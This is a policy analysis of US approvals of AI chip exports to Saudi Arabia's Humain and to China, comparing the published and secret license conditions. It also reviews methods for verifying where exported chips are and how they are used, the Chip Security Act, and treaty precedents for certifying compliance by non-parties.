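Saudi Arabia launched an AI company called Humain in May 2025, the month President Trump visited the Gulf. The kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, the Public Investment Fund, owns it. Asharq Bloomberg's *From launch to IPO* (2026) lists Nvidia, AMD, Amazon, Microsoft and xAI among the partners Humain found in its first 16 months, and puts the possible capacity of its data centers at several gigawatts.

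Trump's trip produced plans to sell chips to Saudi Arabia and the UAE, and eight senators asked the administration to reconsider. In a letter released by Senate Democrats (2025), they warned that China's military might gain access to Saudi and Emirati data centers and train models there. Both countries had worked with Huawei and held exercises with the Chinese army. The senators wanted safeguards to protect human rights and to keep the technology from reaching Russia and China. They also feared that American startups would wait longer for scarce chips.

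Saudi Arabia's negotiations took longer than the UAE's. In October 2025, *Middle East Eye* reported that progress was slow and cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that some US officials worried about Chinese access to the technology.

The approval came the next month, during Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman's first visit to the United States since 2018. The two governments agreed to an AI partnership, and on November 19 the Commerce Department authorized Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, the same limit as for G42. Singh and Sanders, reporting for Reuters, valued 35,000 of these chips at roughly $1 billion. Humain announced the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, about 17 times as many as the authorization allowed.

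Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute estimates that a one-gigawatt data center needs about 500,000 chips. At that rate, the authorized chips would fill a 70-megawatt site. Humain and xAI were planning a 500-megawatt site, so Humain would have to ask Washington for more chips. This let the United States keep leverage over Humain that it later gave up over most buyers in the UAE.

### The unpublished conditions

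The Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* makes both companies' approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements". It does not describe the requirements but says BIS will continually monitor compliance. BIS was still "engaging with the companies regarding these requirements" when Commerce announced the approvals, so some details may not have been final.

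In *US approves sale of 35,000 AI chips to UAE's G42, Saudis' Humain*, Hawkins cited people familiar with the matter who said that the US agreements with the UAE and Saudi governments included terms against diversion to adversaries, but who would not describe the conditions attached to the chips themselves. Humain had also publicly vowed not to buy Huawei equipment. The public record doesn't show whether that vow is a condition of the license, in which case Humain could lose its chips for breaking it, or only a company policy that Humain can change whenever it likes.

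Soliman asked Commerce in January 2026 to publish the requirements. He argued that chipmakers and data center operators need to know the rules before they invest on a large scale, and that public standards would hold every trusted partner to the same protocols for site security, cybersecurity and preventing leaks. He also wanted a fixed timeline between approval and delivery, because AI chips lose much of their value when the next generation arrives.

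Soliman favors more chip sales to the Gulf and argues for publishing the text mainly on commercial grounds. The senators who opposed the sales had a different reason to want the text. They had asked for guardrails, and six months later Commerce said publicly that guardrails existed but did not describe them.

### Deliveries, and the status Saudi Arabia did not get

Some advanced chips are now running in Saudi Arabia. In August 2026, AMD, Cisco and Humain announced that systems built on AMD's MI355X chip were serving Humain's customers "in the Kingdom and beyond", as TradeArabia's *AMD, Cisco and HUMAIN expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026) reported. Commerce had expressed the limit in GB300 equivalents, so AMD's chips may count toward it, but it is not publicly known how much of the allowance they used.

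In October, Humain announced plans for up to 84 megawatts of new capacity with Nvidia. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that the company estimates this at 27,000 chips. It plans to start with Blackwell Ultra, the same generation as the GB300, in the last quarter of 2026 and add Rubin systems in 2027. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 of the 84 megawatts will go to an American customer, which Humain did not name.

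The US raised the UAE's status under its export rules but not Saudi Arabia's. Semafor's *UAE wins access to US AI chips and other advanced technology* (2026) noted that no other Middle Eastern state, not even Israel, had the UAE's new status. BIS's stated reasons, such as the UAE's help against Iran, explain the UAE's promotion better than Saudi Arabia's exclusion. The old worry about Chinese access may have counted against Saudi Arabia, but that is a guess. In August, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Commerce in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) whether it planned to give the same status to other countries outside the export control regimes.

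### The published conditions for China

In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25%. The Bureau of Industry and Security implemented this in a rule dated January 15, 2026. Under the rule, it reviews applications case by case for chips below two performance ceilings, if the exporter certifies a list of facts. The H200 has the same total processing performance (TPP) as the H100, about a ninth of a Rubin's.

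The chip must already have been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. This keeps a company from designing a new chip for China that fits just under the ceilings, as Nvidia had done under earlier rules. The exporter must also show that sales to China will not delay any American customer's order, including new orders, or divert factory capacity from chips for American users. The senators who objected to the Gulf deals had wanted this protection for startups, but Commerce's statement on the Gulf approvals contains no similar requirement.

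The volume limit is set separately for each chip model, at half the total TPP that US customers have received by the date of the application. If US customers had received a million H200s, China could have 500,000. The limit therefore rises as US customers buy more, and AMD's sales do not count against Nvidia's allowance.

The laboratory that tests each shipment chooses its own sample and confirms that the chips are no more powerful than the application states. It must have no stake in the sale apart from its fee and no controlling owner from China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory.

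This testing also helps the government collect its 25%. Factories outside the United States make nearly all of these chips, and the rule covers only exports from the United States, so a chip bound for China has to enter the US first. According to the law firm Pillsbury, a 25% import tariff introduced at the same time covers chips with the performance of the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The tariff exempts nearly all American uses, so in practice it falls on chips headed for China. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the government taxes these chips as imports.

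The customer checks extend the existing military bans to remote access, so neither military users nor companies on BIS's main blacklist may use the chips over a network. The exporter also sends BIS a description of the buyer's customer screening and physical security, but the rule sets no minimum standard for either.

Remote users get the closest scrutiny. The exporter must list every cloud customer expected to use the chips who is in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose parent company has its headquarters in one of them. Because China is on the list, a Chinese cloud company would have to name nearly all the customers it expected to rent the chips to.

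If the buyer rents out computing power, it also may not transfer the weights of models trained on the chips to anyone the license does not name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this could stop a company such as Alibaba from publishing a model's weights for anyone to download, as Alibaba has often done. The term controls who receives a model but places no limit on what the model can do.

The exporter passes nearly all these promises on to BIS. Nvidia has to vouch for what Tencent will let its own customers do, although it earns money from the sale and has little power to inspect a Chinese data center. The rule's list doesn't include regular reports from the buyer after delivery. Humain's secret terms do involve reporting, so they may well be stricter on that point.

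### What became of the China sales

No H200s shipped to China for months. According to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chip Sales to China Held Up by US State Department* (2026), a US national security review was still delaying licenses in early February. Chinese customers were holding back orders until they knew whether licenses would be granted and on what conditions, which suggests that the published rule did not tell them everything a license might contain. A Commerce official told Congress on February 24 that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China.

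The other obstacle was China's government, which restricted purchases of the H200 to support Chinese chipmakers. By March, Nvidia had stopped making the chips for China, according to Semafor's *Nvidia stops making China-bound AI chips* (2026), which cites the *Financial Times*. As of May, Commerce had cleared about ten Chinese firms, but none had received any chips. Beijing eased its restrictions slightly in July. In *Game-changer?* (Feng 2026), analysts say Beijing wanted to relieve a temporary shortage of chips for training while still aiming for self-sufficiency.

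By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, out of as many as 100,000 that Washington had cleared for each, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest outside the mainland. But the US rule still presumes denial for Chinese companies that want the chips in third countries, so if a company chose a data center in Malaysia, for example, it would meet Beijing's condition but the US would probably deny the license. Hong Kong meets both governments' conditions because US export rules treat it as part of China and it lies outside the mainland's customs border.

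*H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) says the chips came too late for Nvidia because Chinese products had already taken over the market. In November, Nvidia said it had stopped shipping H200s to China.

China could have bought hundreds of thousands of H200s but chose to protect Huawei and its other chipmakers. This weakens one argument for conditional access, that it discourages outside states from building a rival chip industry. China might have chosen differently if Washington had offered better chips or a supply that looked more dependable.

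### The licenses that Congress released

Export license applications are normally confidential. In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that it had received a confidential list of the H200 applications. On November 19, 2026, Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the export control law to publish the records.

Companies had applied to send 3,444,160 chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and BIS had approved 879,868, about a quarter. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) reports that the approvals covered 21 applications for H200s and MI325Xs. Nvidia asked to send 445,000 H200s to Tencent alone on December 19, almost four weeks before BIS published the conditions.

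If all the approved chips had arrived, China would have gained more computing power than the largest data center Epoch AI knew of in July 2026 had, though many companies would have shared that power. The roughly 20,000 chips reported by August are about 2% of the approved total.

Reuters' *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reports that the approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent, 75,000 for Alibaba, 43,000 for Baidu and 4,000 for BYD. All four companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026) adds that some of the buyers joined the list only after BIS had approved their licenses.

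### The two cases side by side

The China decision met much more resistance in Congress. Within days, senators noted in a letter that Trump had announced the decision hours after the Justice Department announced a crackdown on a network smuggling the same chips (Senate Banking Committee, 2025). In January the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, despite opposition from a prominent figure in the White House, according to Roll Call (2026). The bill would give Congress 30 days to block a chip export license. By July the Senate Armed Services Committee had added it to its annual defense bill, Forkast reported.

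| | Saudi Arabia (Humain) | China |
|---|---|---|
| Publicity of terms | Quantity published; conditions secret | Rule published in full; license records secret until Congress released them |
| Best chips approved | GB300 | H200 and MI325X |
| Volume limit | Equivalent of 35,000 GB300s | Half the computing power of the same model shipped to US customers |
| Testing | Unknown | An independent US laboratory tests a sample from each shipment |
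| User checks | Unknown, apart from reported terms against diversion | Bans on military users, customer screening, a list of remote users, limits on transferring model weights |
| Political price | A letter of protest from eight senators in 2025 | Letters, a 42–2 committee vote, a bill to let Congress block licenses, and the release of the records |

Chip sales to China would have faced more opposition than sales to Saudi Arabia in any case, because the export controls mainly target China. But publishing the conditions probably added to the opposition, since it gave critics a text to quote and amend. An administration that expects opposition to a sale therefore has a reason to keep the conditions secret.

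### What outsiders could check

Publication let people without access to BIS's files test the China policy. The volume limit is the easiest part to check. To fill every request within it, Nvidia and AMD would have had to ship twice as many of the same chips to American customers:

3,444,160 × 2 ≈ 6.9 million chips.

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent and an MI325X as slightly more, so this would be nearly half of the world's AI computing capacity in January 2026. The requests almost certainly far exceeded what the rule allowed. The approved chips would have required about 1.76 million chips in the United States. That number is more plausible, and an analyst could compare it with estimates of American sales.

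Critics can scrutinize the military ban in the same way. The rule uses BIS's own definitions of a military user and does not refer to the Pentagon's list, so a company on that list can still get chips. Critics can argue that BIS misapplied its definition or that the definition is too narrow, and they can point to the wording that should change.

The committee also named three firms in Nvidia's applications that public reports had linked to a risk of diversion, including Maginfra, a Beijing server maker. Being named does not show that Maginfra diverted any chips. But according to Forkast, BIS cleared Maginfra in July to receive H200s, and Congress can now ask BIS to explain that decision.

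An outsider can't tell whether Humain's planned expansion fits within its license or needs a new one. The 27,000 chips it plans to add are fewer than the 35,000 it is allowed to import, but some will be Rubins, which are more powerful than GB300s, and the AMD systems may already have used part of the allowance. Humain's customers "beyond" the kingdom might all be acceptable to Washington, or the license might not restrict them.

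The same is true of any company's assurance about terms it has not published. Microsoft's president described the conditions on its licenses for the UAE as "very strict", and Nvidia used almost the same words about its licenses for China. Readers can check only Nvidia's description against a published rule.

For ten months, however, outsiders could read the rule's conditions but could not see how BIS was applying them. They learned the names and quantities in detail only because a committee chairman chose to release them. By contrast, the parties to the ozone treaty published both the test for a compliant non-party and their decision on each applicant.

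Some secrecy is reasonable, because a data center's security plans would help thieves and a cloud company's customer list would help its competitors. Soliman's proposal would not expose either, since it concerns the standards that every site has to meet. The parties to an AI agreement could publish those standards, each buyer's name, the quantity approved and the reasons for the decision, and show the security plans and customer lists only to inspectors.

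## What can be verified about chips once they are abroad?

A supplier can check fairly well today whether declared chips are still where the buyer said they would be. It can learn less about who uses them over a network, and very little about what they compute. Security terms are therefore much easier to verify than safeguard terms.

In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) rate ten checks that governments or companies could introduce within about a year. The ratings are their judgments, not test results. The researchers note that most of the checks rely to some degree on documents or other material that the exporter or chip owner supplies and could falsify.

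### Counting the chips

Before an on-site inspection, the company sends the inspector the export license, a list of serial numbers, a map of the racks and the delivery logs. At the data center, the inspector compares the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the list, because checking every chip in a large data center would take too long.

The sample can be quite small. If a fraction *p* of the chips is missing, the chance that a random sample of *n* serial numbers includes at least one missing chip is about

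1 − (1 − p)^n.

Suppose that 1,000 of a buyer's 20,000 chips, or 5%, are missing. An inspector who tries to locate 60 of the 20,000, chosen at random, has a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only 200 chips are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 for the same chance. A supplier that mainly worries about frontier training could accept the smaller sample, because a few hundred chips are too few to train a frontier model.

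The calculation assumes that the inspector has an accurate list. BIS's license and export records show what companies have shipped, but not what each site holds now. Most buyers don't have to keep an inventory for BIS, though validated end users do.

A matching label also doesn't prove that a chip is genuine. In 2026, US prosecutors charged three men connected with the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. According to the indictment, the scheme included showing inspectors non-working replicas with copied serial numbers. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors confirm that the equipment runs and check the labels for tampering. Verifying a working chip's identity cryptographically is a stronger but slower test.

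They rate on-site inspection as highly effective, but it is the most intrusive location check and takes a lot of staff. They think BIS would still be short of resources even with the $450 million the Trump administration requested for it for fiscal year 2027.

Checking chips over live video is cheaper. An auditor tells employees where to point the camera and gives them unexpected instructions, such as opening a certain rack. The researchers rate this method only medium, because AI can now generate convincing video in real time.

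A supplier could also require the owner to hand over a few chips, chosen at random by serial number, at a US embassy or trade office within 24 to 48 hours. A chip that had left the country would probably not get back in time. The owner would lose little, since data centers already replace faulty chips. At one American supercomputing center, operators replaced about 0.45% of 1,056 chips a year. But the embassies would need secure storage and staff who could recognize a fake, and no government yet uses this check for chip exports.

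### Finding a chip by signal delay

A supplier can also check a chip's location without visiting it. A server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a message and times the reply. Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond, so

maximum distance = 200 km per ms × round-trip time ÷ 2.

If a chip's reply to a server takes 10 ms, the signal spent at most 5 ms traveling each way, so the chip is within about 1,000 km of the server. It is probably closer, because cables do not run in straight lines and the equipment adds delays. Radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond, so a very cautious verifier would allow for 1,500 km. A quick reply is good evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is little evidence that it is far away, because a busy network can also delay replies from nearby chips.

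The usefulness of the result depends on which countries are near the landmark. The area within 1,000 km of Singapore includes all of Peninsular Malaysia and none of mainland China, so a reply within 10 ms would rule out mainland China, Washington's main concern about a Malaysian data center. The same radius around Abu Dhabi includes much of Iran. The Iranian mainland is a little over 200 km from the city, so a landmark there would need a reply within about 2 ms to rule out Iran.

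Several landmarks can narrow down the location, because the chip must be where their circles overlap. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes this method and a statistical alternative that compares each delay with past measurements. It treats network measurements as useful alongside other checks but not sufficient by themselves.

The location measurement is typically precise only to the level of a country, according to *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). That may suit a buyer who doesn't want to reveal the exact site. A chip could even delay its replies on purpose so that the result showed only that it was in the permitted region.

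*Location Verification for AI Chips*, the 2024 proposal behind much of this work, came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), an American think tank. It estimated that a software system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Avellar and Grunewald's newer estimate is higher, at just under $1 million for the chip software and $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year for the landmarks. Even so, the yearly cost of a worldwide network would be about 1% of the value of Humain's 35,000 chips, which were worth roughly $1 billion. In 2026, Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen of CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that signal delay was more cost-effective than physical inspection. They favor combining it with a small number of inspections.

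Avellar and Grunewald think it could be ready in about a year, while *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated two to four years. Developers have already made a rudimentary version work on H100 chips, so a basic system within a year seems plausible. A network that could withstand a determined government would probably take longer.

A chip can't reply while it is being shipped, so the method misses anything that happens between the factory and the data center. *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips* (Crouse, 2025), citing Reuters, reports that US authorities have dealt with this in a few cases by hiding tracking devices in server shipments. A capable adversary can also distort the delays or take control of a landmark. If a chip stops replying, it may have been stolen or only unplugged, so someone still has to check in person.

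### Proving which chip replied

The delay is useful only if the right chip sent the reply. Advanced AI chips contain a secret cryptographic key that they can use to sign a message, and the verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. This process, called attestation, can also show that nobody has altered the chip's built-in software.

The buyer's physical access to the chip is the weak point. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, note that Nvidia did not design its protection to resist advanced physical attacks, which might be able to extract the key. They propose identifying each chip by tiny differences that arise in manufacturing. Their program makes different parts of the chip race to add to a shared counter, and the order in which they do so varies slightly from chip to chip. The seller would record each chip's results before delivery.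 A server would later repeat the test with an unpredictable starting number, so that the owner could not send back an old answer.

Tee and Happel tested this on 24 rented H200 chips, running each chip ten times with each of two starting numbers, for 480 runs in all. A single run identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, and taking the better match from two runs identified it every time. This is a promising result from a small test. With one run per chip, a check of 35,000 chips would misidentify about 420 of them at that rate. Tee and Happel have not yet established whether the fingerprint stays the same after a chip has been shipped or restarted, or at a different temperature.

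Each run is also slow, taking about 2.9 seconds, so a 1% variation would add or subtract 29 ms, equivalent to a distance of 2,900 km. For now, the fingerprint looks more useful for confirming a chip's identity than for locating it.

Better physical protection would make the existing keys safer. A flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG) is a proposed design that adds a secure processor to an AI chip and protects it against tampering. The processor would enforce whatever rules the parties had agreed. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* explains that checking location requires only a chip that can reliably prove its identity, not the whole design, but that stronger protection of the key would make the result much more trustworthy. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* argues that a strong enough FlexHEG would make location checks unnecessary,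 since the chip would obey the rules wherever it was.

These are designs for future chips. The H100 appears to have some protection against reinstalling older, less secure software, but probably not enough. A robust scheme could therefore require new chips, and the millions already in use would keep their weaknesses.

Buyers, conversely, worry that the supplier has hidden controls in the chip. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing*, an Oxford study, finds that no single countermeasure protects chip production well enough. It recommends several layers of protection, with the strictest for the most critical chips, and neutral verifiers that rival governments could accept.

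### Nvidia's own software

Nvidia already has a tool that can do part of this verification. It announced the software in December 2025 as an optional way for data centers to monitor power, temperature and faults, and stressed that its chips had no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors. Reuters reported at the time that the software could indicate which country a chip was in, according to The Decoder's *Nvidia develops location tracking for AI chips*. Nvidia made the software generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence, according to Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026).

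A small program that the customer installs on its servers sends data about each chip to Nvidia's cloud service. On newer chips, the program also collects signed evidence of the chip's identity and software, which Nvidia compares with the expected values daily or on request. The program can only observe, so Nvidia could not switch off a smuggled chip it found this way, as Tom's Hardware points out in *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*.

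Nvidia learns nothing from an optional tool about customers who choose not to install it. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software, so that the neoclouds could verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. At the time, the software covered just over 100,000 chips, a small fraction of those in use. The requirement will raise that number, but the announcement did not extend it to other foreign buyers, such as a ministry or an internet company with its own data center.

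According to Nvidia, attestation also works only on its two latest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. Older Hopper chips, including the H100 and H200, can report their condition but can't prove their identity through this service. The stronger check is therefore available for the GB300s approved for G42 and Humain but not for the H200s that reached ByteDance and Tencent.

### The Chip Security Act

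The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require some form of location check. Representative Bill Huizenga introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. The vote came a week after the Super Micro indictment, which Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) says gave the bill new urgency.

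The committee's version of the Chip Security Act would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require that exported chips have a "chip security mechanism" that can show whether someone has diverted them. The mechanism need not use signal delay; a July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee also accepted periodic on-site audits, or regular certification by an American company that controls and operates the chips. Inspections announced in advance would give an operator time to prepare, and Rehman (2026), who disclaims any legal expertise, sensibly points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced.

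The bill would not require chips to enforce any restrictions. According to *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the advocacy group CAIS Action Fund, the bill's text rules out any reading that would require kill switches or geofencing, which stops a chip from working outside a set area. The bill also does not address what a buyer trains on the chips.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them. He made the claim in an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Foster says Nvidia put nothing in writing, and the company did not respond to requests to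 confirm his account. But its decision about two weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence suggests that at least basic tracking is feasible.

The bill is not yet law. In July 2026, it was expected to be part of the Senate's annual defense bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) from Senator Banks's office. Negotiators were still working on the defense bill in November. On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott signaled his support for adding a group of chip bills to it, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year that would require a chip to have a valid license before it could connect.

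### Chips that nobody has declared

All these checks start from a list of chips, so they can show that a listed chip is missing but will not find a data center full of chips that were never listed. Nuclear inspectors learned this in Iraq, where the IAEA concentrated on declared facilities and missed a secret weapons program in the 1980s and early 1990s. The agency later began to use a much wider range of information about each state.

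Smuggling estimates give some idea of how large the gap could be. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. These figures are based on reported cases and other indirect evidence.

The range is wide partly because single shipments can be large. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Grunewald says they vary from a handful of chips to 10,000. One undetected shipment could equal the low estimate for a whole year. That many chips would not matter much for frontier training. Several hundred thousand would be comparable to the largest data center in the world in mid-2026, though they would be spread among many owners and most would be slower than current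 chips.

Nvidia says investigators have found only insignificant diversion, "a drop in the bucket" compared with the computing power China already has. Its claim rests on the cases that have come to light, which give only a minimum for total diversion. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, found in September that restricted Nvidia chips were still reaching China through routes including universities and Southeast Asia, but its findings don't establish how large the trade is.

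If the main chip-producing states were parties to an AI agreement, its inspectors would have an advantage over BIS here. They could add up all the chips the factories had made and sold, then look for any that no buyer could account for. This method would fail for an outside state that made its own chips. For China, the undeclared total could include Huawei's chips as well as smuggled ones.

### Who is using the chips

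Sellers check customers' identities through a process banks call "know your customer". The customer supplies its registered name, owners, directors, addresses and intended use of the chips. The seller screens these details against the government's lists of restricted organizations, often with commercial software that looks for hidden links between companies.

A cloud provider can screen people who rent its chips in the same way. Avellar and Grunewald rate this kind of check as medium. It stops a listed company that applies in its own name, but it works less well against one that has carefully concealed its ownership, because the software can only be as accurate as the corporate records it uses. A check made before the sale also can't show what happens afterwards. Independent auditors could confirm that the provider did the screening properly, but they would rely on many of the same records.

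The November 2026 rule depends on how much computing power a customer can use, which gave providers something else to track. An auditor can check records of which machines each customer had against the bills. A customer that spreads its work over several providers might stay under the limit at each, so the researchers suggest that providers share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

The same records give a rough figure for how much computing a customer has done:

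computing in FLOP = chips × peak speed × share of peak used × seconds.

The rule's threshold of 12,000,000 TPP equals about 760 H100s, each with a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. In about 38 days, a customer running them at 40% of that speed, a reasonable figure for training, would reach 10^24 FLOP, the level at which Trager and colleagues would require a license for a model. A provider that watched for customers near this threshold would therefore notice most of those who could train such a model quickly, even though the rule limits access, not training.

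### Protecting model weights

A buyer may also have to protect the weights of powerful models, its own or those of an American company that rents its data center. The research institute RAND proposed a scale for this in its 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*. It has five security levels, defined by the attackers that a developer could probably keep out:

| Level | Attacker |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
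| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state cyber forces |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states |

An auditor can confirm many of the measures that the lower security levels require, such as limits on how many employees can copy the weights. Testers can also attack the system with permission. The site fails if they get in, but if they don't, the supplier learns only that the site can resist attackers about as skilled as the testers, and few private firms could imitate a leading intelligence service. RAND thought in 2024 that no developer could yet reach SL5 and that getting there would need help from governments.

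Data centers in outside states may also face attack by the host government. An American company could meet SL3 in such a country and still lose its model weights if the host decided to take them. Encryption that the chip enforces would help, but it depends on the same physical protection as the chip's identity key.

### What the chips compute

Of the safeguard terms, a cap on training would matter most to an AI agreement and is the hardest to verify. Billing records show how much computing a customer did, but 10^24 FLOP could be a training run or a few months of a model answering questions. An auditor can check whether the declared use fits the customer's business. Avellar and Grunewald give this check a low rating, since a front company can claim to be in a business that needs a lot of computing power.

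The best evidence of how the owner is using the chips would come from the chips themselves. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), another RAND report, describes six layers of verification, one of which uses security features built into the chip. The chip would keep a record of its activity that the verifier could analyze without seeing the owner's secrets. This layer has unsolved technical problems, and the parties might have to replace chips that weren't secure enough.

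Yonadav Shavit described in 2023 how inspectors could use such records to check a training run. From time to time, each chip would record a hash of the model weights in its memory, a short code that reveals nothing about the weights but changes if they do. The developer would keep a full account of the training run. An inspector would collect the hashes from a random sample of chips, check them against that account, and repeat small parts of the training to confirm that it produced the recorded weights. A hash that matched no declared run would show that the chip had been used for something else.

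The other layers depend less on the chip. The parties could attach separate monitoring devices to the machines, or they could interview people and protect whistleblowers. Monitoring devices avoid the need to trust the chip's maker, but they would have to be built, tested against attack and accepted by a buyer who might suspect they were used for spying. Interviews need no new technology, but they are more likely to uncover a large project that dozens of engineers know about than a small one, and an engineer in an authoritarian state takes a serious risk by talking.

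A requirement to test models for dangerous abilities has a similar weakness. An inspector can watch the tests and repeat them on any model that the buyer hands over. But without reliable records from the chips, the inspector has to take the buyer's word that there are no other models.

### Which terms a supplier could enforce now

| Access term | Best check | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the chips at the approved site | Surprise inspections and serial numbers | Available today, for declared chips |
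| Keep the chips in the approved country | Signal delay and attestation | A basic version is close; a robust one needs better-protected chips |
| Screen remote users | Identity checks and audits | Available today, but weak against concealed ownership |
| Limit each customer's computing power | Allocation and billing records | Available today, if the provider's records are honest |
| Protect model weights | Audits and simulated attacks | Available up to about SL3; beyond that, largely trust |
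| Stay under a training cap | Records kept by the chip, or monitoring devices | New hardware |
| Test every dangerous model | Repeating the tests | Trust that the buyer has declared every model |

If an agreement had to take effect before new hardware was ready, it might limit the number of chips instead of capping training. At 40% of peak speed, 760 H100s would need more than ten years to reach 10^26 FLOP, which is a hundred times the threshold in the certification plan. An outside state with no other chips could not secretly complete a training run of that size in any useful time, and inspectors could verify this by counting the chips.

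The limit would have to fall as algorithms improved. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given ability drops by two-thirds each year. At that rate, the same chips could match that model in little more than a year if they started two years later. A limit low enough to be safe would also not interest a buyer such as Humain, which plans to install hundreds of thousands of chips. For a buyer of that size, a supplier would have to operate the data center itself, insist on monitoring hardware, or accept the buyer's word about training.

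## Who decides that an outside state complies?

A certifier has to decide whether the evidence from inspections and chip records is good enough for the supplier to ship. Existing treaties and laws give this job to the buying state itself, a meeting of the treaty's parties, international inspectors, private auditors or the supplier's government, and all five have a record of failures.

### The buyer's own certificate

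The easiest arrangement is to let the outside state certify itself. The Stockholm Convention restricts toxic chemicals that persist in the environment, such as DDT. A party may export certain listed chemicals to a non-party only if that state sends it a certificate each year. The convention's guide to the procedure, *Export to a non-Party State*, explains that the certificate must give the intended use and commit the importing state to limit releases of the chemical and follow the treaty's rules on stockpiles and waste. The state attaches supporting documents, such as its laws.

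No treaty body approves the certificate. Only the exporting state has the formal power to stop the shipment, by refusing to sell. The exporter has 60 days to forward the certificate to the secretariat, so the chemicals may arrive before the secretariat learns of the sale.

Under the Minamata Convention on mercury, a party that wants to sell mercury to a non-party also needs that state's written consent, and the non-party must certify that it has measures equivalent to those required of a party (Zoï Environment Network, 2024). In guidance drafted for the convention's first conference, the certificate is a section of the consent form. The convention exempts mercury for laboratory-scale research from its trade rules. An AI agreement could likewise exempt a few dozen chips for a university, which would save the certifier a lot of work at very little risk.

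Under Article X of CITES (1973), the treaty on trade in endangered species, a party may accept a non-party's documents in place of CITES permits if they substantially conform to the treaty's requirements. Each party decides for itself, so one may accept a document that another rejects.

The CITES parties later tightened this rule because smugglers seemed to be choosing routes through non-parties. CITES *Resolution Conf. 9.5 (Rev. CoP16)* recommends that parties reject a non-party's export permit unless it names a competent authority, gives the specimen's origin, and certifies that a scientific institution has found that the export will not harm the species' survival. The non-party must also have sent current details of these bodies within the past two years. A customs officer can then at least find out who signed the permit and ask for the scientific advice. Parties to an AI agreement could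 likewise ask an outside state to name its AI regulator, and refuse certificates from a state that has none.

It is hard to tell how well the chemical certificates work. The Stockholm Convention's list of certificates received since its 2013 conference has one entry, for a flame retardant that China exported to the United States in April 2017. There may be very little such trade, or exporters may not be submitting the certificates. In 2019 the convention's parties concluded that the procedure needed to become more effective, and asked for more information about it and about which states had accepted which controls.

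Burundi shows how badly self-certification can fail. In the 1980s it was outside CITES and was one of the two main routes for illegal ivory and rhino horn. CITES's *Ivory Stocks in Burundi and Djibouti* (1989) records that Burundi's government formally promised to follow the treaty's ivory controls but kept authorizing illegal ivory. The trade ended only after a new government took power in 1987 and banned it.

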